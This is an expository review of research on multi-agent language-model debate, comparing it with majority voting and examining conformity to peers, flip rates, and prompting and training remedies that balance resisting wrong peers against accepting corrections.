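When a group decides by majority vote, a flip changes its final answer only if it changes which answer has the most votes. Suppose two of five agents have the right answer, the other three agree on a wrong one, and both members of the minority switch to it. That makes two harmful flips, but the group's answer was already wrong. If instead three agents are right and one of them switches to the wrong answer shared by the other two, that single harmful flip makes the group's answer wrong.

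Beneficial flips work the same way, so agents can become more accurate individually without making the group's answer more accurate. If five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time all adopt their majority's answer, their average accuracy rises by almost 14 points, but the majority answer stays the same.

### The vote with and without peers

Hao and colleagues found a similar result with GPT-4o. On the 1,040 questions where the five copies had disagreed, 36.9% of the first answers were right. Individual accuracy rose to 42.2% when the agents reconsidered alone and to 45.9% when they also read their peers' answers and reasoning. The table shows the group's accuracy on all 4,900 questions.

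| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy answers once | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each copy reconsiders alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after the copies see peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after they see peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Debate in which agents read their peers' full responses used 57% more tokens than having each agent reconsider alone, and the group's accuracy was the same. Debate corrected 107 majority answers that were wrong after reconsidering alone, but it also made 107 right ones wrong. The margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 points either way, so a small benefit or a small harm is still possible. The test also covered only one exchange of messages, among agents that all ran the same 2024 model.

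The roughly 190 extra correct answers that the agents gave after reading their peers therefore brought the group no net gain. Many were probably added to majorities that were already right.

In an October 2026 study of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, Batra and colleagues found that debate improved on a vote on the first answers by about one point in two of the models. The gain in the third was smaller and could be due to chance. But debate also raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with reconsidering alone. Anyone who treats a unanimous answer as safe would be worse off after debate, even if the group's final vote was slightly more accurate.

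### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a plain vote on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, common sense and two MMLU subjects. Each group consisted of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy when every agent reads every other agent's responses.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
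|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote beat debate for both models, and more rounds made debate worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where the vote was right on 99% of questions and a two-round debate on 76%. Without arithmetic, both methods averaged about 73%, and debate did better on four of the other six benchmarks. The vote's advantage was clearer for Llama-3.1-8B, where it did better on five of the seven benchmarks.

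A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 81% of the time on arithmetic, and its mistakes were probably scattered over many different numbers, so the right answer nearly always had the most votes before the copies read one another's answers.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how agents update. Each agent keeps a score for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total score. In each round, the agent reads the previous answers and adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it. Suppose an agent's scores add up to $S$ and the correct answer's share is $p$. If all agents are alike, each of the $n$ answers it reads is right with probability $p$, so on average $np$ of them are right. The expected new share is

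$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

An agent with 6 points on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one point for each. If three are right, its share is $9/15$, still 60%. If four are right, the share rises to 67%, and if two are right, it falls to 53%. Debate can move the agent a long way on a given question, but the movements average out to zero. This makes the process a martingale, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

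This result is for the average agent, but the model implies a small loss for the majority vote. Five agents with these scores have a correct majority on 68.3% of questions before the debate. Afterwards they have all read the same five answers, so they are more often wrong on the same questions, and the majority is correct on 67.5%.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote on first answers becomes more reliable as agents are added, even if each agent gives the right answer well under half the time, provided that no wrong answer is more likely. The proof therefore doesn't cover questions on which the copies share a misconception.

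The proof that debate is neutral requires what Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), call homogeneous agents and uniform belief updates. Real models don't meet the second condition exactly, because many follow a majority more readily than its share of the votes justifies. This raises the average agent's accuracy toward that of the majority, which would explain why Hao and colleagues' agents improved individually after reading their peers' responses although their vote did not.

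*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote. Like Estornell and Liu, Hu and colleagues treat debate as inference about latent concepts, and they assume, among other things, that at least one agent starts with a correct response. The two theories make different assumptions, which may explain their apparent conflict.

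Debate improves answers on average only if correct answers influence agents more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tried several interventions that help correct responses survive from one round to the next, and report notable improvements over standard debate. Zhu and colleagues propose starting with more varied answers and having agents communicate calibrated confidence. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (ICML 2026) uses peer prediction, in which agents make forecasts about one another. All of these methods need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is a poor signal in the models measured so far, and debate can make it worse.

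### Correct answers that lose the vote

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. After answering once, the agents revised twice, either reading all nine peers' answers (debate) or seeing only their own previous answer (self-correction). In all six combinations of model and question set, the agents' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well after debate than after self-correction. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 4.2 points on a 100-point scale after self-correction and 1.4 after debate.

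Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often at least one of the ten agents had the right answer after the last round. They call the difference between this figure and the vote's accuracy the oracle gap, because a perfect judge, or oracle, would pick the right answer whenever an agent had it.

| Questions | Model | Vote after self-correction | Vote after debate | Some debater right | Oracle gap |
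|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 58.8% | 64.5% | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 53.0% | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.3% | 48.7% | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-8B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 19.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7% | 45.0% | 69.3% | 24.3 |

Debate did worse than self-correction in every row, though the differences for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the paper's summary says 2.1 to 3.4). Nearly all of the extra tokens are input, since every agent processes nine other agents' reasoning in each round.

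The largest gap, 32.3 points for Ministral-8B on GSM-Hard, is probably inflated by a 350-token limit on each response. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of the model's answers under debate were unusable, because it wrote longer responses after reading its peers' answers and reached the limit before finishing. The researchers raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard. Ministral-8B's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers on GSM-Hard, and this may be largely because their responses were cut off before the answer. The next largest gap is Llama-3.1-8B's 24.3 points.

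Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the oracle gaps to agents adopting the most common answer, but a gap also appears when agents never see one another's answers. In the paper's figures for GSM-Hard, the gap for self-correcting agents was 9.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 13.7 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.7 and 9.3 after debate. Debate narrowed the gap partly by removing correct minorities. At least one Qwen2.5-7B agent was right on 70.3% of questions under self-correction, but on only 64.5% after debate. A small oracle gap can therefore mean either that the group is voting for the right answers or that debate has eliminated them. Some of the gap is also due to chance, because at least one of ten agents guessing among four options will usually be right.

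Flip rates can mislead because they are shares of different totals. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B agents abandoned 12.9% of their correct answers on MMLU-Hard and fixed 18.9% of their wrong ones. About 60% of the answers were right, so harmful flips affected about 7.7% of all answers (12.9% of 60%) and beneficial flips about 7.6% (18.9% of 40%). The flips therefore roughly cancelled before the vote, although Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret the rates as a gain for the agents that the vote then cancels.

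In another control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their peers' reasoning about the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B groups scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard with the unrelated reasoning, significantly better than the 58.8% they scored with their peers' reasoning. The unrelated text may have helped by showing correct arithmetic steps.

### Strong and weak models in one group

A group made up of copies of one model has no stronger or weaker members, so Wynn and colleagues built ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They sampled 100 questions per task, repeated each run with five random seeds, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The table shows how many points debate added or removed.

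| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
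| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons and raised it in nine. It hurt every group on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, but helped six of the ten on GSM8K, a set of math word problems where an agent can check a peer's working. The scores have standard errors of up to about four points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence of an effect.

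The largest loss, too large to be noise, came from a group of one Llama and two Mistral models, which fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU after debate and did worse than Mistral alone. The group with one of each model gained most on that task, rising from 57.8% to 63.4%, but remained 19 points behind GPT-4o-mini alone. No group beat GPT-4o-mini by more than 1.4 points on any task, with or without debate. Debate can recover some of the accuracy lost when weak models vote alongside a strong one, but asking only the strong model usually avoids that loss.

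Correct agents made harmful flips most often when neither peer agreed with them, and less often as support grew. Wynn and colleagues attribute this pattern to social influence, though an agent that two competent peers contradict also has a reason to doubt itself. In a group of three, an isolated agent's flip rarely changes the vote directly, because if its two peers agree with each other, the majority is already wrong. Most of the losses in the table must therefore come from correct agents that had at least one ally. An isolated agent's flip can still affect the final answer, because it removes the only member that could have persuaded the others.

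Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found much larger gains on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has four to nine characters, who are knights (always truthful), knaves (always lying) or spies (who can do either), and the agents must work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Teams of three first assign all the roles, then discuss one character at a time and revise. The group votes on each character, and GPT-5 breaks any ties.

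After debate, the group completely solved 69% of four-character puzzles, up from 17%, and 36% of eight-character puzzles, up from 3%. Before debate, the average agent solved 35% of the four-character puzzles, twice the group's share, which can happen when two weaker agents outvote a strong one that is often right. The default team combined gpt-5-nano with the weaker qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite, so debate may have helped mainly by letting the strong model explain its solution. But the study did not test the agents going through the puzzles step by step alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

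Wrong majorities seldom corrected themselves. Agents that started a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they started in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, gpt-5-mini 30.0% and gemini-2.5-flash-lite 3.6%. Agents in the minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. Wu and colleagues found that reversals of a wrong majority were rare but had the strongest positive link with a puzzle's final score, which is to be expected if the group's answer depends on a vote.

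In Wu and colleagues' study, a team's starting accuracy predicted its final accuracy better than any other factor. Three copies of gpt-5-nano beat three of gpt-4.1-mini at every difficulty level, and a team of three different strong models did slightly better still. Mixing models did not make up for weak ones. Larger teams also did better, but the researchers enlarged the team by adding their strongest agent, so the improvement may have come from that agent's strength rather than the team's size. Teams that began without a clear majority gained more from debate. Neither a second pass through the discussion nor visible confidence scores made a significant difference.

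### When to overturn the majority

If a correct minority often survives the debate but loses the vote, a better way of counting votes might recover its answer. Among the debate designs Motger and colleagues reviewed that specify how the group decides, only 5.2% weight the votes, for instance by confidence.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, trained a small classifier to decide when the group should adopt the minority's answer. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them, about one in four. Always siding with the minority would therefore be wrong about three times in four, and a rule that overturns majorities improves accuracy only if it is right more often than it is wrong.

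The classifier, a set of decision trees, estimates the probability that the minority is right from 22 features of each debate. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as how often they endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the minority kept its position and whether it offered new arguments. Four describe the votes, and eight come from GPT-4o, which rates each side's reasoning without knowing the correct answer. The rule overturns the majority only when the estimated probability exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the net gain while preserving at least 95% of correct majorities.

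The rule overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and so recovered 22% of the correct minorities. The net gain was 30 questions, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points from the majority vote's 74.3%. The rule worked best on GSM8K, where all 11 reversals were right, probably because the debate clearly shows when a minority has pointed out a calculation error. When GPT-4o read the whole debates and picked a side, it recovered 70 correct minorities but wrongly overturned 94 majorities, for a net loss of 1.37 points.

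He and colleagues conclude that another language model shares the debaters' blind spots, while a classifier based mainly on behaviour does not. The comparison may be too harsh on GPT-4o. The paper assumes the majority was right whenever the minority was wrong, so it counts no splits in which both sides were wrong. If that were true, the group would have been right on only 74% of the remaining questions, no more often than on those that split two to one, which seems unlikely. Some of the 94 "wrong" reversals probably replaced one wrong answer with another, which would not have lowered accuracy. GPT-4o also had no threshold that let it intervene only when it was confident.

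The gain of 1.71 points is probably optimistic as well. The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each benchmark on the same predictions they used to report the results, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. With a single threshold for all six, the best gain was 1.08 points. Retraining with 20 random seeds always produced a gain, but this tests only the randomness in training, not whether the rule works on new questions. The rule also has to be trained on debates with known answers. He and colleagues compare it with the vote after debate, not with a vote on the three first answers, so their results don't show whether debating and then overturning some majorities beats voting without a debate.

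## Holding firm against wrong peers while accepting corrections

A rule that overturns the majority vote can recover the right answer only if some agent still holds it when the debate ends. Researchers have therefore also tried to make agents harder to sway, through instructions or further training. Many tests of these remedies use only wrong peers, so they measure whether agents resist wrong answers but not whether they accept corrections. In August 2026 Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies with both wrong and correct peers.

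### How far four peers move a model

The 23 open-weight models were released between 2023 and 2026 and have 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question alone and then under 18 further conditions: five levels of pressure from wrong peers, one with four right peers, and the six remedies, each tested with wrong peers and with right ones. Each peer was a single line in the prompt, such as "The answer is A", attributed to another AI assistant. The models had to answer immediately in every condition except under one remedy, using a single letter for multiple-choice questions.

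The table shows the share of initially right answers that models exchanged for the peers' wrong answer, averaged over the 23 models.

| Peers in the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong, stated plainly | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong, "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
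| Four wrong, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Going from one wrong peer to four doubled conformity on MMLU. When models changed a correct MMLU answer under four plain peers, they switched to the option those peers had named 84% of the time, compared with about a third expected from arbitrary changes. Instability alone therefore does not explain the changes.

The short reason, that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", was not specific to any question. It raised conformity by two points on MMLU, and in only 14 of the 23 models. This experiment gives little support to Hussain and Nielbo's conclusion that models treat a stated reason as evidence.

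Replacing one of four wrong peers with a right one cut conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. Devil's Advocate, one of the six remedies, serves as a control because it also leaves three peers on the wrong answer but has the fourth give a different wrong one. It hardly reduced conformity, so the right peer helped by giving the right answer rather than by breaking the unanimity.

Models varied widely in how often they gave up right answers. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat gave up 83.7% of its right answers when faced with four wrong peers, and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up 1.8%. Among the models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B gave up 3.4% and Granite 4.1 30B gave up 21.5%. A model that was steady on one set of questions was not always steady on others. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice sets, gave up 63% of its right answers on SimpleQA.

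More accurate models conformed less (a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA), but conformity had no relation to the number of parameters a model uses at each step (+0.01 on MMLU). The lack of a relation holds only for larger models, because the comparison left out models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, which conformed most in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. The relation with accuracy was even stronger across the 57 MMLU subjects, with a correlation of −0.92 when results were averaged over the models.

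Lucky guesses explain some of this. To reduce their effect, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model also kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, and the link with accuracy remained.

These rates probably overstate how often models would yield in a real debate, because the second prompt doesn't show the model its own first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, that omission made Qwen3.5-4B far more likely to yield.

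In the same data, models were easier to correct than to mislead. When the peers were right and the model had been wrong, the models adopted the peers' answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA, all well above the rates at which wrong peers overturned right answers. This is the opposite of what Qu and colleagues reported for four smaller models, and it suggests that models yield more readily when they have less reason to be sure. But the scripted wrong answers were sometimes implausible, which makes them easier to resist.

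### What resistance costs

Hussain and Nielbo place each method on a graph, with receptivity on one axis and resistance on the other. Models with no remedy are one point, and the five remedies that demand an immediate answer are five more. They then fit a straight line through the six points by least squares. On MMLU, the published averages give approximately

$$\text{resistance} = 104.1 - 0.48 \times \text{receptivity},$$

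with both in percent. Along this line, each extra point of resistance costs about two points of receptivity. The line accounts for 88% of the variation among the six points on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo call it the resistance–receptivity frontier. Averaging different models together did not create it, because the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all of them on the other two sets.

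Four of the five remedies come from earlier work. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues proposed Devil's Advocate and Question Distillation, which here tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers. Weng and colleagues proposed Empowered Persona, which describes the model as a confident, independent expert, and Reflection, which tells it to reconsider the question on its own merits. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the fifth, Anchored Reconsideration, hoping to improve both measures. It tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right and it is wrong.

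The table shows the change in resistance, then in receptivity, in percentage points. The last row is the sixth remedy, which lets the model reason before it answers.

| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
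| Reflection | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

Reflection increased resistance to wrong peers the most on all three datasets, but it also reduced receptivity to corrections the most. Question Distillation had the best tradeoff on MMLU, losing little more than one point of receptivity for each point of resistance gained. Devil's Advocate lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU, so its small average gain is unreliable. Anchored Reconsideration did no better than the older instructions. Hao and colleagues tested an instruction that also reduced both harmful and beneficial flips.

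An instruction to be independent gives the model no information about whether its peers are right on a given question, so it changes how much weight the model gives them in every case. The effect resembles moving the cut-off on a medical test. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and only a more informative test reduces both.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on who is usually right when the model and its peers disagree. If the model is right in a share $f$ of these disagreements and the peers in a share $g$, a remedy changes accuracy on them by

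$$f \times \Delta\text{resistance} + g \times \Delta\text{receptivity}.$$

With the MMLU figures, Reflection improves accuracy only if the model is right about 1.9 times as often as its peers when they disagree. Suppose the model that is right 70% of the time faces two independent peers as good as itself. When both peers give the same different answer, the model is right in 12% of cases and the peers in 84%, so Reflection would lower accuracy on those questions by about 12 points. For the model that is 98% sure of its answer, the shares are 74% and 25%, and Reflection would raise accuracy by about 2 points. These estimates are rough because the measured averages come from four peers rather than two, but they suggest that such instructions help a strong model among weak ones and lower accuracy in a group of equally good models whose errors are independent.

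The test puts the instructions at some disadvantage. Reflection originally gave the model another turn to reconsider, whereas here the model must reconsider and answer in a single letter. Anchored Reconsideration tells the model not to change an answer, but the prompt doesn't contain that answer. Each remedy was also tested in only one wording, and a reworded or multi-turn version might do better. The frontier is good evidence about short instructions to models that answer immediately, but agents in most debates don't answer that way.

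### Working the answer out first

The sixth remedy tells the model to reason step by step, in up to 2,048 tokens, before deciding. It was the only one that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, though neither gain was statistically significant. At its receptivity of 61.8%, the fitted line predicts a resistance of 74.2%, and the models reached 77.5%. This 3.3-point gap could also be due to chance. Question Distillation was 1.9 points above the same line. On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning first fell slightly below the line.

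Hussain and Nielbo then divided the MMLU subjects by whether a model can work out the answers. They classed 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, as derivable. The other 37, such as history, law and virology, depend mainly on recall.

| Subjects | Measure | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivable | Resistance | 70.7% | 77.9% | +7.2 (+2.0 to +12.4) |
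| Derivable | Receptivity | 62.9% | 72.5% | +9.6 (+0.4 to +19.2) |
| Recall | Resistance | 76.3% | 77.1% | +0.9 (−4.1 to +6.4) |
| Recall | Receptivity | 57.9% | 56.7% | −1.3 (−7.4 to +5.0) |

Both measures rose on derivable subjects, and neither changed much on recall subjects. The derivable subjects were harder for the models, so better knowledge of them doesn't explain the gain. Hussain and Nielbo attribute it to derivation giving the model evidence that doesn't depend on its peers. SimpleQA questions offer nothing to derive. GPQA questions do, but these models answered only 37% of them correctly, and a wrong derivation doesn't help a model judge its peers' answers.

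They drew the line between derivable and recall subjects after seeing the pattern across the three question sets, which makes it easier to find a split that fits. To check the split, they gave a rater only the written rule and the list of subjects, and the rater agreed on 56 of the 57, all but astronomy. They also cut each list in half and found the difference between derivable and recall subjects in both halves. These checks show that the rule is clear and that the result doesn't depend on a handful of subjects, but both reuse the same models and questions, so a new question set would be a better test.

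The study also lacks a condition in which the models reason without peers. The questions a model "got wrong" are those it missed when it had to answer at once. If it then reasons and reaches the right answer, the study counts this as a correction accepted from peers, although the model might have found the answer by itself. This probably explains some of the 9.6 points. In a standard debate, the agents already write out their reasoning in round 0, so they would have most of this advantage before they read anyone else's answer. The result is a good argument for having each agent reason before it sees its peers' answers, but weaker evidence that reasoning makes a model better at judging those answers.

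The peers in all these conditions were also scripted and unanimous, and the models answered them only once. In live debates, a wrong agent meets correct peers much less often, because copies of one model often start with the same mistake, as they did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates.

### Peers that have agreed before

Real peers also have a history with the model. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a test that measures the effect of this history by imitating a quiz contest with three to six other players. The researchers first record the answer a model gives alone. They then write four earlier rounds, varying how many of them show the other players agreeing with the model's answers, from none to all four. In the current round, each player either supports or opposes the model's answer.

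They called this share of agreement "trust" in 2025 and "rapport" in a later version. "Rapport" is the better word because a player earns it by agreeing with the model, whether or not the model is right.

Qwen2.5-14B was more likely to follow its peers when it had rapport with them, meaning they had agreed with it before, whether they were right or wrong. When they opposed a right answer with the least plausible wrong option, the model kept its answer 73.6% of the time if they had never agreed with it before and 51.2% if they always had. When they offered the right answer to a question the model had missed, rapport raised its correction rate from 67.1% to 72.5%. Rapport therefore made the model about 22 percentage points more likely to give up a right answer, but only about 5 points more likely to correct a wrong one. Past agreement is weak evidence that a peer is reliable, since the model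 may have been wrong too, and a peer that always agrees with a model probably shares its errors.

Song and colleagues report that models lose more right answers than they gain through social interaction. The study's design contributes to this. When a model is wrong, only one of the three ways a player can behave gives the right answer. Another repeats the model's mistake, and the third gives a different wrong answer, so the model has little good information to use.

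Researchers tested prompting and two kinds of training on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Without any remedy, the models averaged 57.1% accuracy alone and 52.4% with peers. A prompt that described the model as confident and independent left average accuracy with peers unchanged, though it raised some models' accuracy alone. On difficult mathematics problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.2% to 67.0% alone, but only from 39.0% to 44.4% with peers. A second prompt, which asked models to reflect on their answer and revise it, lowered average accuracy with peers to 48.2%.

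The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to reproduce short model answers to questions that came with peers' responses. Accuracy fell to 54.1% when the models answered alone and 45.1% when they saw peers' responses. The share of errors they corrected rose by 6.6 percentage points, but the share of right answers they kept fell by 16.3 points, so this training made them more likely to yield to their peers.

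The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training strengthens the better ones. The best version rewarded only correct final answers and included peers in the training prompts. Models trained this way scored 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers. Both scores were much higher than before training, but peers still lowered them by about 5 points, as they had before. The training apparently made the models better at answering questions but did little to change how they dealt with peers. Rewarding the models for reasoning as a debate between inner voices brought no further benefit.

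*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, the version published in 2026, reports that larger models are more resilient and benefit from prompting, while reinforcement learning mainly helps smaller ones. In the 2025 version, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model lost about 12% of its accuracy to peer influence and the 3-billion ones about 6%, averaged over trained and untrained variants. Hussain and Nielbo found no effect of size. Given these mixed results, a designer shouldn't count on a larger model being steadier just because it is larger.

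### Training on both kinds of persuasion

The training in KAIROS rewarded right answers equally whether the model had kept its own or accepted one from a peer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on equal numbers of each case.

They had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, so that each discussion branched into a tree. Some prompts told the speaker to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, and others told the listener to resist or to accept. Each reply $y$ then received a score:

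$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \text{ replies to } y} s(y').$$

The first term of a reply's score is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply scores well if it is right or leads to right answers later. In one example, a listener insists on Shirley Bassey when another speaker wrongly suggests Paul McCartney, and the reply scores highly because two right answers follow. Where two alternative replies gave different answers, the researchers trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. They did this separately with examples of resisting, examples of accepting, and a balanced mixture of both.

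Half of the conversations written to test the models moved from a right answer toward a wrong one, and half moved the other way. The table shows how often each model ended on the right answer, first when it had to resist the change and then when it had to accept it.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3%, 65.6% | 27.1%, 59.2% | 54.5%, 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 20.9%, 62.6% | 27.6%, 57.4% | 41.7%, 66.2% |
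| Resisting only | 64.7%, 22.4% | 54.7%, 19.4% | 50.7%, 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0%, 59.2% | 61.7%, 60.2% | 80.4%, 68.7% |

Training models only to resist wrong peers reduced their acceptance of corrections by about 40 to 48 points, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-70B, it didn't improve resistance on average, because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training improved both measures in the two Llama models. In Mistral-7B, it doubled resistance but reduced acceptance of corrections by 6 points, about as much as the variation between runs.

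This trade-off is much better than any the instructions achieved, and the models had no extra information about their peers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied what determined whether the trained Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its current answer and to the proposed alternative predicted its choice 96% of the time. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The training had apparently taught the model to compare the two answers using its own knowledge, which is sensible because a model may recognise a right answer that it failed to produce.

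Hussain and Nielbo argue that rising above the frontier requires new information rather than new wording. Balanced training suggests an exception, because a model's own estimate of each answer's plausibility can be information it had but didn't use.

However, balanced training may have taught Llama-3.1-70B mainly to answer from memory. In this test, the answer a model has to keep or give up comes from a prepared conversation, so a model that ignored the conversation and answered from memory could score well in both halves. After the training, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 74.6% over the two halves, close to the 73.1% it had scored alone on a different sample of trivia questions. Answering from memory would still be useful among weaker peers, but it wouldn't help on questions where only the peers have the right answer.

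In two-model discussions, the result for untrained models depended heavily on which model spoke first. If Llama-3.1-70B spoke first and then heard Llama-3.1-8B, the pair did nearly as badly as the weaker model alone. The first speaker is also the first to read the other's answer, so it is the first that can be persuaded to change its own. Balanced training of the larger model raised the pair's average from 71.7% to 74.2% and removed most of the effect of order. It also helped on common-sense questions, which the training hadn't included. On these, untrained pairs averaged 78.5% or 73.2% depending on the order, while pairs with the trained model averaged 77.7% or 78.5%.

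*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes training with a related aim, in which reasoning models learn to compare competing solutions and revise errors after feedback from peers.

### Evidence about who is right

When a model can't check an answer itself, it can still learn something from how reliable each peer has been. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five earlier questions and every peer's answers to them, without marking which were right.

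Simply training a model on such histories taught it to pick between its peers' answers instead of solving the problem. In the first experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong, and the researchers rewarded the model for correct final answers. Qwen2.5-3B then solved 73.0% of a set of mathematics problems when it saw the peers' answers, but only 5.4% when both peers were wrong. The same model trained without peers solved 64.9%. (The percentages imply a test set of only 37 problems.) The model trained with peers also paid little attention to their records. When the two peers switched roles for the last question, its accuracy fell only to 62.2%, whereas a model that trusted the peer with the better record would have adopted that peer's wrong answer.

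To address this, Zhou and colleagues split the task into two stages. In the first, the model summarizes how reliable each peer has been, based only on the history. In the second, it reads this summary with the new question and the peers' current answers. Because the model writes the summary before seeing the new question or answers, it can't judge the peers by how plausible their latest answers sound. They also rewarded smaller models for naming the most reliable peer.

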